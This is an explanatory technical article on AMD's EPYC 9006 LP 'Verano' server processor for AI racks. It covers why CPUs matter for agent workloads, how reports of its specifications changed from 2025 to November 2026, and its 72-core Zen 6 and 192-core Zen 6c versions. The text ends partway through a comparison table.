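# AMD EPYC 9006 LP "Verano": a server processor for AI racks

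## What the processor beside the AI accelerators does

The EPYC 9006 LP, code-named Verano, is a server processor that AMD designed to sit beside AI accelerators and keep them supplied with work. AMD plans to ship it in 2027. It showed the processor in October 2026 at the summit of the Open Compute Project, an organization founded by Meta that promotes standardized server specifications (Martin, 2026, *6 Big Intel, AMD And Nvidia AI Data Center Announcements At OCP*). An accelerator is a chip specialized in the arithmetic of AI models. Most accelerators are GPUs (graphics processing units), which engineers first developed for drawing 3D games. The processor next to them, such as Verano, is a CPU (central processing unit), the same general kind of chip that runs a laptop.

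Running a model mostly means multiplying very large tables of numbers, and a GPU can split that work into thousands of small operations and do them at once. According to *CPUs are Back* (Wong and Patel, 2026), CPUs are 100 to 1,000 times worse at this arithmetic. CPUs are better at code that branches, where each instruction may depend on the result of the last and a delay anywhere holds up the rest. Operating systems, databases, compilers and web servers are all code of this kind. Without CPUs, a rack of GPUs could not receive a request, read a file or run a program that the model had written.

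### The path of one request

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal in many steps and calls other programs, known as tools. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent as a loop in which an ordinary program, the orchestrator, repeatedly calls the model for reasoning and a sandbox for action until there is a result. The sandbox is an isolated environment where the agent's tools and code run, and its files and running programs persist between steps.

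Suppose a user asks such an agent to repair a program that fails a test.

1. The orchestrator assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the descriptions of its tools, the user's request and the history so far. This runs on an ordinary processor, often in a different machine from the GPUs.
2. The host processor, meaning the CPU attached to the GPUs, receives the text and converts it into tokens, the whole numbers that a model takes as input.
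3. The host processor groups the request with others into a batch and launches the work on every GPU that holds a part of the model.
4. The GPUs read the prompt and then produce the answer one token at a time. After each token the host processor steps in again. It checks whether the answer has ended or contains a tool call, and if not, it launches the next round.
5. The answer, perhaps a command to change one file and rerun the test, goes back to the orchestrator, which passes it to the sandbox. The sandbox's processor does the editing, compiling and testing. The GPUs meanwhile serve other requests, if there are any.
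6. The orchestrator adds the test's output to the history and begins again with a longer prompt, or reports to the user that the test now passes.

The GPUs run only the model's arithmetic. How much the other work matters depends on how long it takes, which several groups have measured.

Much of the slowdown caused by the host processor comes from launching GPU work late. Chung, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference*, point out that GPUs sharing one model must regularly exchange results, so a late launch on one leaves all the others idle. Agents also add work for the host, which converts the whole prompt into tokens again at every turn, even though the GPUs can reuse earlier computation for the unchanged part, often more than 95% of the prompt. With long prompts and large batches, this conversion took up to about 80% of the time before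 the first token of the answer.

Chung and colleagues then varied the number of CPU cores, the units that execute programs, on servers with four or eight GPUs. Moving from one core more than the number of GPUs to a generous allocation, at most eight cores per GPU, cut the wait for the first token by a factor of 1.47 to 7.11. The smallest allocation is very tight, because the serving software runs more processes than there are cores. Racks designed as a unit start with more cores per GPU. Wong and Patel list one Venice, the main EPYC 9006 processor of 2026, for every four of AMD's MI455X accelerators, and expect its fast version to have up to 96 cores, or 24 per GPU. At that ratio, a shortage of cores seems unlikely, and the speed of each core probably matters more.

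The tool step can be much longer. In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) ran five agent applications on two machines. Searching a large document collection on the CPU took up to 89% of the total time, and a chemistry tool working on heavy molecules took up to 88%. An agent for arithmetic problems, by contrast, spent most of its time in the model. For a coding agent, running code took 25% to 38% of the time on the machine with the weaker GPU and up to 65% on the one with the stronger GPU, because tools take a larger share of the total time when the model answers faster. The machines also had different CPUs, so the GPU may not explain the whole difference. Two of the researchers work for Intel, which sells CPUs.

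Chang and colleagues studied ten applications and found that in five of them, tools and their environments took the most time or tied with the model for the most. Ordinary processors do not do all of this work. In the automated-research application, experiments took 90% of the time, but the sandboxes they ran in included GPUs.

*TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) priced the processor time and memory that sandboxes used on a set of programming tasks that need no GPU of their own. Sandboxes made up 16% of the total cost with GPT-6 Sol, 34% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74% with GPT-6 Luna. Their share tends to rise because the price of model output at a given level of ability has dropped steeply over the past year, while the rent for ordinary processors has barely changed.

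### AMD's three processor jobs

AMD (2026) divides this work, along with the ordinary business software that agents use, into three jobs and offers different EPYC 9006 processors for each. In the processor names, SP7 refers to a larger package and SP8 to a smaller one.

| Job | What runs there | What it needs most | AMD's processors for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sandbox | Agents, their tools and the code they write | Many threads | SP7 with up to 256 cores; SP8 where power is scarce |
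| AI host node | Preparing data and scheduling work for the accelerators | Fast cores and fast links | High-frequency SP7; EPYC 9006 LP (Verano) |
| General-purpose server | Databases, storage, business applications | A balance of speed, capacity and price | SP8 with 8 to 128 cores |

Each of these cores can run two threads, or streams of instructions, at a time. For the host node, Wong and Patel list much the same features as AMD (high speed per core and fast connections), plus large caches and high memory bandwidth. These features are meant to shorten the slowest responses, because a whole group of GPUs has to wait for the slowest launch.

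AMD bases its sales argument on the claim that sandboxes need threads above all. The company says its 256-core part runs the most agents per watt, but according to its footnotes, the agent counts are estimates based on the number of available threads. Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, tested what shortens an agent's work on the CPU. They recorded a model's answers to 39 terminal tasks and replayed them on an Intel desktop processor, so every run did identical work. Going from one core to four made a single agent at most 5% faster at the median, and going from four to eight made almost no difference. Raising the clock from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz made a single agent 15% faster, and 34% faster when eight agents ran at once.

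So a single agent usually gains little from extra cores and something from faster ones. Chang and colleagues found an exception in tasks they picked for heavy compiling and code execution, where extra cores sped up the sandbox enough to leave the model as the slower part. Many threads are useful mainly for running many agents, each with its own sandbox. But the number of threads is a poor guide to how many agents a processor can support, because a sandbox is busy in bursts and nearly idle while its agent waits for the model. Li and colleagues let sandboxes share processors and completed 3.8 to 10 times as much work as with a fixed reservation for each. With sharing, the limit depends on I/O, memory and how much the bursts overlap.

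AMD expects all this to enlarge its market greatly. Dan McNamara, who runs its server business, wrote in AMD's *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* (May 2026) that chatbots needed one CPU for every four to eight GPUs, while agents push the ratio toward one to one, chiefly through separate racks of CPUs. At that time, AMD forecast a server-processor market of more than $120 billion by 2030. By July the forecast was above $200 billion, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026), and DIGITIMES has since reported a figure of about $220 billion. The market is about $25 billion today, according to Outlook Business.

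These are AMD's own forecasts for products it sells. An eightfold rise between 2026 and 2030 would require growth of roughly 68% a year, and an estimate that nearly doubles within three months cannot be very firm. However, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reported that AMD's server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses both more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, which fits the forecast of rapid growth.

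### One machine for two jobs

The host processor often has spare cores. At first sight, this makes AMD's division harder to justify, because the agents' code could run on those cores instead of on a second machine.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Measurement-Driven Diagnosis and Mitigation of Host-CPU Co-location Interference*. On a server with two older EPYC processors, they served a small language model from one GPU while running eight other programs, one at a time, on the same CPUs. The web server nginx cut the model's output by 78.8%. Compiling the Linux kernel, which resembles what a coding agent does, cut it by more than 45%, and the file compressor 7-Zip cut it by only 5.4%. The GPU itself did not slow down, but it received less work because of delays while the host processor was scheduling requests and building batches.

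The type of program only weakly predicts how much it slows the model. In *Blink* (2026), a different file compressor running on the host of an Nvidia H100 GPU reduced the model's throughput by a factor of 3.8, and the slowest 1% of first tokens took up to 139 times as long. The two experiments differed in both hardware and compressor, and it isn't clear which explains the difference in results.

The serving software can be protected, but giving the other programs a lower priority did little in the tests of Cheng and colleagues. Giving the main serving thread real-time status, so that the operating system always runs it first, worked for most programs and kept the loss of output below 7% for six of the eight. Programs that strain caches and memory had to be moved to the second CPU, leaving the CPU nearest the GPU to the serving software. Combining the two measures held the loss below 6% in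 the three mixed cases that the group tried, which included nginx and the kernel build. However, with the protections that the group's procedure selected, the other programs lost on average about half of their normal speed, a serious slowdown for an agent waiting on a compiler.

Separation also adds time for network transfers. When Chang and colleagues spread the parts of a document-search application over several machines, these transfers grew to 67.5% of the total time with ten requests at once. A sandbox that exchanges short commands and test results would send far less data, but one that streams pictures of a desktop might not.

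AMD's division of the work into three jobs is a guide to reserving resources, not a list of three kinds of chip, since AMD's own catalog puts SP7 under two of them. The work that feeds the GPUs needs cores, cache and memory bandwidth that no other work can take when it needs them. A separate machine is the simplest way to guarantee that.

### How a server processor is put together

A core fetches and executes a program's instructions. With simultaneous multithreading, each core runs two threads at once that share most of its circuits, so 256 cores offer 512 threads. The second thread uses circuits that the first leaves idle, so it adds much less performance than a second core would.

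Main memory is slow compared with a core, so the chip keeps copies of data in current use in a small, fast memory called a cache. Caches come in levels, and the largest in an EPYC processor, the level-3 (L3) cache, serves a group of cores.

Since 2019 AMD has built its server processors with separate chiplets for the cores and for the connections to the outside. A chiplet is a small piece of silicon that does part of a processor's work and shares a package with others. Wong and Patel explain that small pieces are easier to manufacture without defects, and that AMD can offer many core counts by varying the number of chiplets of a single design. The company can also switch to a different kind of core and keep the rest.

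The core complex die (CCD) is the chiplet that holds the cores and their shared L3 cache. In the previous generation, EPYC 9005, a CCD has either 8 larger cores or 16 compact ones, and both types have 32 MB of L3 cache (AMD, 2025). Sixteen 8-core CCDs make a 128-core processor, and twelve 16-core CCDs make a 192-core one. In Venice, according to Wong and Patel, a CCD has either 12 fast cores or 32 dense ones, so eight CCDs give 96 or 256 cores.

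CCDs reach one another, memory, accelerators and other devices through a chiplet called the I/O die. EPYC 9005 has one I/O die in the middle of the package. Venice has two, so some traffic has to cross from one half of the processor to the other.

A memory channel is an independent data path between the processor and its memory. Channels work in parallel, so their bandwidths add up. On Venice each channel moves 8 bytes per transfer and makes up to 12,800 million transfers per second, and there are 16 of them:

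16 × 8 bytes × 12,800 million per second = 1,638.4 GB/s

This figure is AMD's theoretical maximum for one processor. Channel width differs between types of memory, so the number of channels alone is a poor way to compare processors that use different types. This applies to Verano, which uses a type of low-power memory first developed for phones and laptops.

The processor exchanges data with other chips over links. PCIe is the industry's standard link for accelerators, network cards and storage. It consists of lanes, and a typical accelerator uses 16. xGMI is AMD's own link, which in EPYC 9005 servers joins two processors so that each can use the other's memory. In those servers, xGMI and PCIe share the same physical connections, so each xGMI link takes the place of 16 PCIe lanes, and the server designer has to decide how to divide the connections between them.

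The socket is the mount on the circuit board that holds the processor, and it limits how many memory channels and PCIe lanes the processor can provide. Engineers also call the processor itself a socket, as in "a two-socket server". xpu.pub lists 16 memory channels and 96 PCIe lanes for the SP7 socket, and 8 channels and 128 lanes for the smaller SP8.

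## What Verano is, and how its description changed from 2025 to November 2026

Verano belongs to the EPYC 9006 series, the sixth generation of AMD's server processors. AMD divides the series into four lines. Three have a socket in their names (9006 SP7, 9006 SP8 and 9006X SP7), and the fourth, 9006 LP, is Verano. "LP" presumably stands for "low power", after the low-power memory Verano uses.

### The EPYC 9006 family

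AMD presented all four lines on 23 July 2026 at Advancing AI, its yearly product event. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* lists these specifications and dates from the event:

| Line | Code name | Cores | Memory | Main use | Planned arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9006 SP7 | Venice | Up to 256 | 16 channels of DDR5 | Dense racks for agents; AI host node in fast versions | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
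| 9006 SP8 | Venice | 8 to 128 | 8 channels of DDR5 | Business servers, small sites | First half of 2027 |
| 9006X SP7 | Venice-X | Up to 96 | 16 channels of DDR5 | Simulation, large-scale analytics | Second half of 2027 |
| 9006 LP | Verano | Up to 72 | 24 channels of LPDDR5X | AI host node | Second half of 2027 |

Venice-X is the 96-core Venice with an extra layer of L3 cache. It has 1,152 MB of L3 in total, or 12 MB per core, about three times as much per core as the other SP7 processors. It uses the same socket and memory as those processors.

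Verano differs more from the other lines, but like Venice, it uses cores of the Zen 6 generation. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, makes both processors with its 2-nanometer process, according to the Ukrainian outlet Компьютерное Обозрение's *AMD показала нове покоління серверних процесорів EPYC «Verano»* (2026). AMD also promises common software and security features across the series, so programs for Venice should run on Verano too.

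Verano's main distinction is its memory. A processor works only with the kinds of memory that its circuits support, and LPDDR5X modules do not fit in DDR5 slots. A server maker can offer many SP7 processors on one board, from the fast 96-core version to the 256-core one, but must design a separate board for Verano.

AMD had a reason not to move the whole series to LPDDR5X memory. In *A Look Ahead* (2026), Madhu Rangarajan, AMD's vice president for server products, expects DDR5 to remain the standard for general-purpose servers for years, partly because its protection against memory errors is more mature. LPDDR5X modules may at first suit only certain uses, mostly those where software can tolerate hardware faults.

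AMD's July keynote slides (AMD, 2026) show both Verano and the high-frequency Venice as host-node processors. Verano can also do other work, and StorageReview reports that some customers plan to use it as a general-purpose processor where whole-system performance per watt matters most to them.

The code names also cause confusion. AMD mostly uses "Venice" for the DDR5 processors, but it lists Verano on a slide whose title refers to a "Venice" portfolio. News about Venice can therefore seem to cover Verano, even though AMD plans to deliver the two about a year apart.

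### 2025: a name, a year and a wrong guess about the cores

AMD introduced the name Verano at its Advancing AI event in June 2025. It planned to use the processor in its 2027 AI rack, together with that year's accelerator generation, the Instinct MI500. AMD did not say which cores Verano would have.

Some of the press speculated about Verano's core generation. TweakTown's headline, *AMD confirms next-next-gen Zen 7-based EPYC 'Verano' CPUs*, presented Zen 7, the generation after Zen 6, as a fact. In the article, the writer expected Zen 7 but added in parentheses that AMD "didn't confirm this part". Wccftech considered either an upgraded Zen 6 or Zen 7 likely.

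The guess was reasonable because AMD had announced Venice with Zen 6 for 2026, and a processor with a new name one year later looked like the next generation. But the July 2026 roadmap shows a new AI rack every year and a new EPYC generation only every two years (Zen 5 in 2024, Zen 6 in 2026 and Zen 7 in 2028). The 2027 rack falls between generations, so Verano, its new host processor, uses Zen 6 cores.

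On AMD's roadmap, the seventh EPYC generation, code-named Florence, uses Zen 7. That generation will have its own AI host processor, Ferrara, for the 2028 rack, so AMD evidently intends to keep a separate host processor in its range.

In November 2025, AMD mentioned Verano again at a meeting for financial analysts. AMD's (2025) summary of the meeting has one sentence on the 2027 rack, which names Verano, the MI500 series and network chips code-named Vulcano, but gives no specifications for the processor. This description is now partly out of date, because the July 2026 slides list different network chips, Como and Monza, for that rack. The pairing of Verano with the MI500 has not changed.

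### April to July 2026: the first specifications

At the end of a general post about memory on 6 April 2026, Rangarajan placed Verano in the sixth EPYC generation, which settled that it would use Zen 6 cores. Rangarajan also wrote that Verano would be available in 2027 and would be AMD's first server processor to support LPDDR5X on SOCAMM2, a small replaceable module.

The news spread slowly. In *AMD EPYC Verano CPUs Will Support LPDDR5X SOCAMM2 Memory*, Mujtaba wrote that people had missed the memory support, and corrected the earlier impression that Verano would use Zen 7. Both the memory support and the Zen 7 correction rest on AMD's own post, so they are better supported than most of what the press has written about the processor since.

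On 23 July, AMD announced Verano's product name, EPYC 9006 LP, and a clock speed of up to 5 GHz. Neither the company's description of the processor nor the keynote slides include the number of cores.

The 72-core figure appears in StorageReview's comparison, which draws on AMD's sessions and footnotes. A later Korean report also attributes the figure to AMD, so AMD probably gave it in a session or a briefing. StorageReview also lists 24 memory channels and an xGMI link to the accelerators at 112 billion transfers per second. It gives no size for the L3 cache and says the size depends on the core count, which implies that AMD plans several versions of Verano with different numbers of cores.

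On the same day, Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD EPYC Verano "Highest Frequency" & Venice-X "3D V-Cache" CPUs Launch*, reported that AMD had confirmed both processors for the following year. The "Highest Frequency" label in the title could mislead because, according to AMD, some versions of Venice-X reach 5.15 GHz, while Verano and the fast version of Venice both reach 5 GHz.

The press and at least one seller also assigned Verano to SP8, the smaller of the two Venice sockets. VRLA Tech's *AMD EPYC AI Host Node CPU*, a product page from a company that builds AI systems, lists SP8 next to the 72 cores. AMD's July description does not support this, since it gives a socket for the other three lines but none for the 9006 LP.

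### October 2026: another socket, then a chip on stage

A different socket name, SB1, appeared on 8 October, a few days before the Open Compute Project summit. Shilov (2026), in *AMD's EPYC Verano AI host CPU will reportedly use a special SB1 socket*, reported that Verano would have a separate socket and repeated the figures of 72 cores and 24 memory channels. The name came from a cooler maker's listing. Cooler makers need to know a socket's dimensions early, so the listing is better evidence than a guess, but it is not a statement by AMD. Shilov also asked in the subheading how many Verano processors there would be.

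Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, gave a keynote at the summit in San Jose on 12 October. *AMD 차세대 서버 CPU에 LPDDR5X…저전력 D램 수요 확대* (박, 2026), an article for the Korean outlet iNews24, reports that AMD showed an actual Verano chip there for the first time, and includes AMD's photographs of Su presenting it. *AMD’s Helion Rack Packs 32,768 Zen 6 Cores* (Schroth, 2026) also reports that Su showed the first EPYC with LPDDR memory, in a keynote that was more about racks of CPUs than about GPUs. Martin counts the new memory interface among the summit's main announcements, along with Helion, AMD's new rack design for agents.

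The presentation itself is therefore well documented. The new core count that appeared in the coverage has weaker support.

Wedelek (2026), in *AMD prezentuje procesory EPYC Verano dla AI*, listed up to 192 Zen 6 cores, SOCAMM2 memory, xGMI at 112 Gb/s, the SP8 platform and a release in 2027. Most of this had been circulating since July. Only the core count was new, and it was more than two and a half times the earlier figure. Wedelek names AMD as the source of the article. Компьютерное Обозрение wrote on 16 October that the series was originally meant to have no more than 72 cores and that AMD had confirmed versions with up to 192.

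In a more cautious Korean article on 13 October, 박 attributed the possibility of 192 cores to the foreign press, noted that this differs from the 72 AMD had given before, and concluded that the final configuration still needed confirmation.

None of these three articles quotes Su on the number of cores or cites an AMD document that gives it. Wedelek's article includes an AMD post from the day of the keynote, but that post only announces that Su is taking the stage and that highlights will follow in further posts. The agreement between Wedelek and Компьютерное Обозрение adds little evidence, because their specifications are so similar that both may come from one earlier report. Both also place Verano on SP8, without mentioning the SB1 report from the week before.

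AMD probably did give the figure of 192, since two outlets attribute it to the company and one of them describes it as a change from an earlier plan. That evidence is still secondhand, whereas AMD itself published the details of the 5 GHz clock and the LPDDR memory.

According to a description that Компьютерное Обозрение relayed from open sources, the chip Su showed on stage has eight CCDs, two large I/O dies and four memory controllers, which manage traffic to the LPDDR5X. Judging by their size, the CCDs are the 12-core type with fast Zen 6 cores, not the 32-core type with denser Zen 6c cores, so eight of them would hold 96 cores. If the description is right, Su did not show the 192-core version. Both published core counts can still be correct if AMD plans one version with fast cores and another with dense ones.

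### November 2026: the type of core

TecStudio's *AMD EPYC Verano terá até 192 núcleos e memória LPDDR5X para servidores* (2026), published by a Brazilian outlet on 11 November, reported that AMD had given more details of the processor. It again reported up to 192 cores, and identified them as Zen 6c. Wedelek had written only of Zen 6, which can mean either the whole generation or its faster core.

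This detail makes the October reports easier to reconcile. A version with 192 dense cores would need different CCDs from those in the sample that Su showed, so the photographs are not evidence against it. In July, AMD described Verano as a host processor with fast cores, but relatively few of them for its series. A 192-core version would also suit work that needs many threads, including the general-purpose use that StorageReview mentioned that month.

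### Named and shown, but not launched or shipping

AMD named Verano in 2025 and showed a chip in October 2026. It has not launched the processor, meaning that no specific models are for sale, and it is not yet shipping any to customers. Articles about the EPYC 9006 series often confuse these stages, partly because AMD presented four product lines together that will arrive at different times.

AMD's July press release, *AAI 2026*, announced the launch of the "6th Gen AMD EPYC" processors. Verano belongs to that generation, but the keynote slide of products announced at the event includes Venice and leaves out Verano. AMD also published far more about Venice, including the model number, list price ($14,904) and power rating (600 watts) of the 256-core EPYC 9996. StorageReview found several other Venice model numbers in AMD's footnotes and reports none for Verano.

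The product name may have added to the impression that the processor had launched. AMD's July description calls the 9006 LP "formerly codenamed" Verano, a phrase companies normally use once a product is ready for sale. AMD used it at least five months before the year it plans to deliver the processor.

The chip on stage shows that AMD has a physical sample, but it does not show that the product is finished. A photograph cannot show how fast the sample runs or whether it runs reliably. Companies often make changes between the first samples and the version they sell.

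Reports that the series is "shipping" refer to Venice. On 28 July, xpu.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 “Venice” to 256 Cores* (2026) described the first Venice models as already shipping. AMD said at the event that Venice was in production, and that cloud services and servers from other manufacturers would be available from the fourth quarter. A processor can thus be shipping to server makers before most customers can get a machine that contains it. Amir (2026) noted in the headline of *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip* that the full range would not ship until 2027.

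AMD's documents from April and July give only 2027 as the year for Verano. StorageReview's account of the July event narrows this to the second half of 2027, and VRLA Tech lists the same half-year. StorageReview's dates are for platforms, the systems built around a processor, so AMD could deliver the first Verano chips to server makers somewhat earlier, as it did with Venice.

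## Cores: 72 fast ones or 192 dense ones

Verano will come in two versions, and each of the published core counts belongs to one of them. Slides that AMD showed in November 2026 give the processor up to six working CCDs, each with either 12 Zen 6 cores or 32 Zen 6c cores. TecStudio reproduces the slides, and ServerNews' *Процессоры EPYC Verano 9006 LP для суперчипов AMD выйдут в следующем году* (2026) describes the same layout. Multiplying gives both totals:

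- 6 CCDs × 12 Zen 6 cores = 72 cores
- 6 CCDs × 32 Zen 6c cores = 192 cores

Each core runs two threads, which makes 144 threads in the first version and 384 in the second.

The 72-core figure also came from AMD. A slide from its July press briefing, which Mujtaba reproduced at the time, lists 72 cores and 5 GHz. AMD described only the fast version then. It may have added the dense one later or planned both from the start.

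The chip Lisa Su showed in October may therefore have had 72 working cores instead of 96, if two of its eight CCDs were inactive.

| | Zen 6 version | Zen 6c version |
|---|---|---|
| Working CCDs | 6 | 6 |
| Cores per CCD | 12 | 32 |
| Cores / threads | 72 / 144 | 192 / 384 |
| Highest clock speed | 5.3 GHz | 4.1 GHz |
| L3 cache per CCD | 48 MB | 128 MB |
| L3 cache in total | 288 MB | 768 MB |

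These are the figures for the largest model of each kind. AMD has not published a list of models.

### The same core in two sizes

A core design is a compromise between work per clock cycle, clock speed, power use and chip area. *AMD Zen 6*, Rißka's article for the German site ComputerBase, gives this as the reason AMD again makes two kinds of core.

AMD began doing this two generations ago with Zen 4c. According to SemiAnalysis, AMD kept the Zen 4 architecture and saved a lot of area in the physical design, where engineers turn the logic into transistors and wires. The two cores had the same instruction set (the commands a processor can execute), so programs could run on either without changes. They also did the same work per cycle.

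The dense cores take up less area but have a lower top speed. Circuits that switch five billion times a second need stronger transistors and wider spacing, so engineers who accept a lower speed can use smaller transistors and pack them more tightly.

Estimates of how much area Zen 6c saves come from measuring chips and pictures. Chips and Cheese's *CES 2026* (2026) put the 32-core CCD at about 165 mm², after AMD displayed a Venice processor without its lid. Wccftech gives about 155 mm², roughly twice the size of the 12-core CCD. With 2.67 times as many cores in twice the area, a Zen 6c core, including its share of the cache and other circuits, takes up about three quarters as much space as a Zen 6 core. The core by itself probably shrinks by more than a quarter, because both kinds of core have the same amount of L3 cache.

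By these estimates, the 192-core Verano needs 930 to 990 mm² of silicon for its working CCDs, and the 72-core version needs about half that. The dense version probably costs more to make, although AMD has not published a price for either.

AMD sells Venice with either 96 fast cores or 96 dense ones, which allows a direct comparison. Tom's Hardware's *AMD’s 256-core Epyc 9996 ‘Venice’ claims up to a 3.4x jump* does not name the core type of each model, but the cache sizes indicate it. The EPYC 9686F has 384 MB of L3, which fits eight 12-core CCDs. The EPYC 9656 has 512 MB, which fits four dense CCDs, each with 24 of its 32 cores enabled.

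The fast model's boost clock, the highest speed a core reaches when power and temperature allow, is 5 GHz. The dense model's is 3.7 GHz, or 26% lower. The base clocks, which AMD specifies for heavy sustained work, are only 10% apart, at 3.4 and 3.05 GHz, so a fast core has its largest advantage when few of its neighbors are busy. The dense model has a power rating of 400 watts, against 500 for the fast one.

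AMD says Zen 6 does about 27% more work per cycle than Zen 5, with gains of about 20% in ordinary applications and 31% in AI-related ones. TecStudio attributes this gain to the Zen 6 core but doesn't give the test conditions. But according to Rißka, AMD measured Zen 6c, comparing 16 active cores in one dense CCD with 16 Zen 5 cores spread over two CCDs.

Rißka found this comparison odd and remarked that companies usually depart from the standard single-core measure when another gives a larger number. The cache may have helped, because if AMD left all 128 MB switched on, each of the 16 active cores had 8 MB, twice as much as each Zen 5 core. Rißka nevertheless expects the fast core to do about as much work per cycle as the dense one. ServerNews reports that Verano has the same instruction set and work per cycle as Venice. Core for core, then, the two versions of Verano differ mainly in clock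 speed.

### From 5 GHz to 5.3 GHz

The November slide lists Verano with a clock speed of up to 5.3 GHz, 6% higher than in July. AMD has not explained the increase. The slide is good evidence that 5.3 GHz is AMD's current target for the Zen 6 version.

TecStudio and ServerNews both report 4.1 GHz for the Zen 6c version, and TecStudio attributes the figure to AMD. According to Tom's Hardware, the 256-core Venice uses the same dense cores and also boosts to 4.1 GHz. Both November figures are therefore well supported as AMD's specifications, although nobody outside the company has tested them.

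These clock speeds are peaks. AMD has not published a base clock for either version, so it is unclear how fast each will run with all its cores busy. Verano may not be the fastest processor in its series, since TecStudio gives the same 5.3 GHz for Venice-X.

### Equal cache per core

Both versions have 4 MB of L3 cache per core, according to ServerNews, and the totals follow from that:

- 72 cores × 4 MB = 288 MB
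- 192 cores × 4 MB = 768 MB

AMD's website already lists a Venice model, the EPYC 9966, that supports the 192-core figure. It has 192 cores, 384 threads and 768 MB of L3, exactly what six full dense CCDs would provide. The dense Verano therefore probably has the same set of working cores as this Venice, with different memory and links around it. The EPYC 9966 boosts to 4 GHz, close to the 4.1 GHz reported for Verano.

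Dense cores used to have less cache. Zen 5c had only 2 MB of L3 per core, half as much as Zen 5, which could slow programs that keep a lot of data in use. xpu.pub points out that AMD has now removed this difference.

A single thread may have more cache available on the dense version. Cores share the L3 of their CCD, so a thread whose neighbors are idle can use much more than its 4 MB share. It can use up to 48 MB on a 12-core CCD and could use up to 128 MB on a 32-core CCD, or 64 MB if the cores form two separate groups of 16. Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD's Zen 6 EPYC Venice Pictured as a 256-Core Monster*, saw two such groups in a picture of the chip, but AMD's pictures have proved unreliable on this point. A lone thread with a lot of data might therefore slow down less on the dense version than you would expect from the clock speeds.

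Smaller models could also have more than 4 MB of L3 per core, because AMD can switch off cores in a CCD and leave its cache on. xpu.pub cites the EPYC 9176F, a Venice with 16 cores and 192 MB of L3, which implies four CCDs with four active cores in each. AMD could make a similar Verano for customers who need few cores and a large cache.

### Six working chiplets in a package for eight

TecStudio and ServerNews both report that Verano's package has eight CCDs, two of which are inactive. ServerNews calls these two "mechanical". If all eight worked, Verano would have the same core counts as Venice, 96 or 256.

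A mechanical die is a piece of silicon included for its physical properties rather than for computing. It may be blank or a real chip that failed its tests. The lid and cooler press down on the processor, and an empty position would leave part of that surface unsupported. The package also heats and cools thousands of times over its life, and silicon expands less than the material beneath it. Filling every position spreads the pressure and strain more evenly.

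Venice may also contain this kind of silicon. Chips and Cheese noticed eight small dies beside its I/O dies and thought they were either structural silicon or capacitors, which smooth the power supply.

Neither TecStudio nor ServerNews reports why AMD stopped at six CCDs, so any explanation is inference. The simplest is that a host processor doesn't need more. The fast version already has more cores per accelerator than most serving software can use, and two more CCDs would take power from the others. Memory bandwidth is another possible reason, because Verano has only about half as much as the fastest Venice, and eight full CCDs would have to share it.

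It is also unclear why AMD did not design a package with six positions. Keeping the Venice arrangement of eight CCDs around two I/O dies would save engineering work and let AMD use familiar assembly methods. But xpu.pub reported in July that Verano has a different package from Venice, so the saving can only be partial. At that time, AMD had not disclosed whether Verano would use chiplets or one large chip. The November description shows that AMD kept separate CCDs and changed what surrounds them.

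The two inactive dies are unlikely to be spares. Chipmakers normally test chiplets before mounting them, so AMD has little reason to add two extras to every package in case others fail. The inactive dies don't offer an upgrade either, because a blank die has no cores to switch on and a failed one may not work. AMD could later build a Verano with eight working CCDs, but it has announced no plan to do so.

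### The 2-nanometer process

According to AMD's November slide, TSMC makes the CCDs with N2P, a version of its 2-nanometer process. Such process names no longer match the size of any part of the transistor.

The 2-nanometer generation uses a new transistor shape. In the older FinFET, current flows through an upright fin, and the gate that switches it covers three sides. In the new transistors, current flows through thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each one, which gives it better control and reduces leakage. According to Mujtaba, the new generation offers 10% to 15% more speed than the previous one at the same power, or 25% to 30% less power at the same speed, and fits up to 15% more transistors in the same area. A designer can also take part of the speed gain and part of the power saving.

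AMD doubled the cores in a dense CCD from 16 to 32 and quadrupled its cache mostly by making the chip bigger. Wccftech estimates that the dense CCD grew from about 85 to 155 mm². A 15% gain in density accounts for much less of the increase.

Larger chips are more likely to contain a defect, and AMD has allowed for this with an extra core. Rißka reports in *Epyc mit Zen 6* that the dense CCD physically has 33 cores, of which AMD switches on at most 32. AMD confirmed this when asked and said it can switch off any of the 33, so a CCD with one faulty core can still go into a full 32-core product. A 192-core Verano would therefore contain 198 Zen 6c cores in its working CCDs, with six switched off.

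This is new for AMD's server CCDs but common elsewhere. Intel, for example, enables at most 42 or 43 of the 44 cores on one of its Xeon 6 chiplets. Rißka also noticed that 33 cores don't fit the four-by-eight grid in AMD's published pictures, and that some of these pictures show the wrong kind of core. Su held up a real chip in October, so photographs of it are better evidence than AMD's illustrations.

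The slide lists N2P only for the compute dies. The I/O dies probably use an older, cheaper process, as Wccftech reports for Venice, but AMD's choice for Verano is not known.

### Two tasks on each version

A calculation shows how much the choice of core matters. It assumes that both kinds do the same work per cycle, that no task waits for memory, and that a thread running alone reaches its core's highest clock speed, which is 5.3 GHz for the fast cores and 4.1 GHz for the dense ones.

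With all cores busy, the clocks would be lower, so the example uses 3.6 GHz for the fast version and 2.8 GHz for the dense one. These estimates come from the base clocks of 500-watt Venice models, which Tom's Hardware lists as 3.75 GHz with 64 fast cores, 3.4 GHz with 96 fast cores and 2.85 GHz with 168 dense cores. The example leaves out the gain from running a second thread on each core, which should help both versions in about the same proportion.

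The first task, launching the next round of work on the GPUs, takes an assumed 10 million clock cycles on one thread. The second is to run 1,152 independent program tests of one billion cycles each, enough to occupy all 144 threads on the 72 fast cores or all 384 on the 192 dense ones. Each fast core runs 16 tests, compared with six for each dense core.

| Task | 72 Zen 6 cores | 192 Zen 6c cores |
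|---|---|---|
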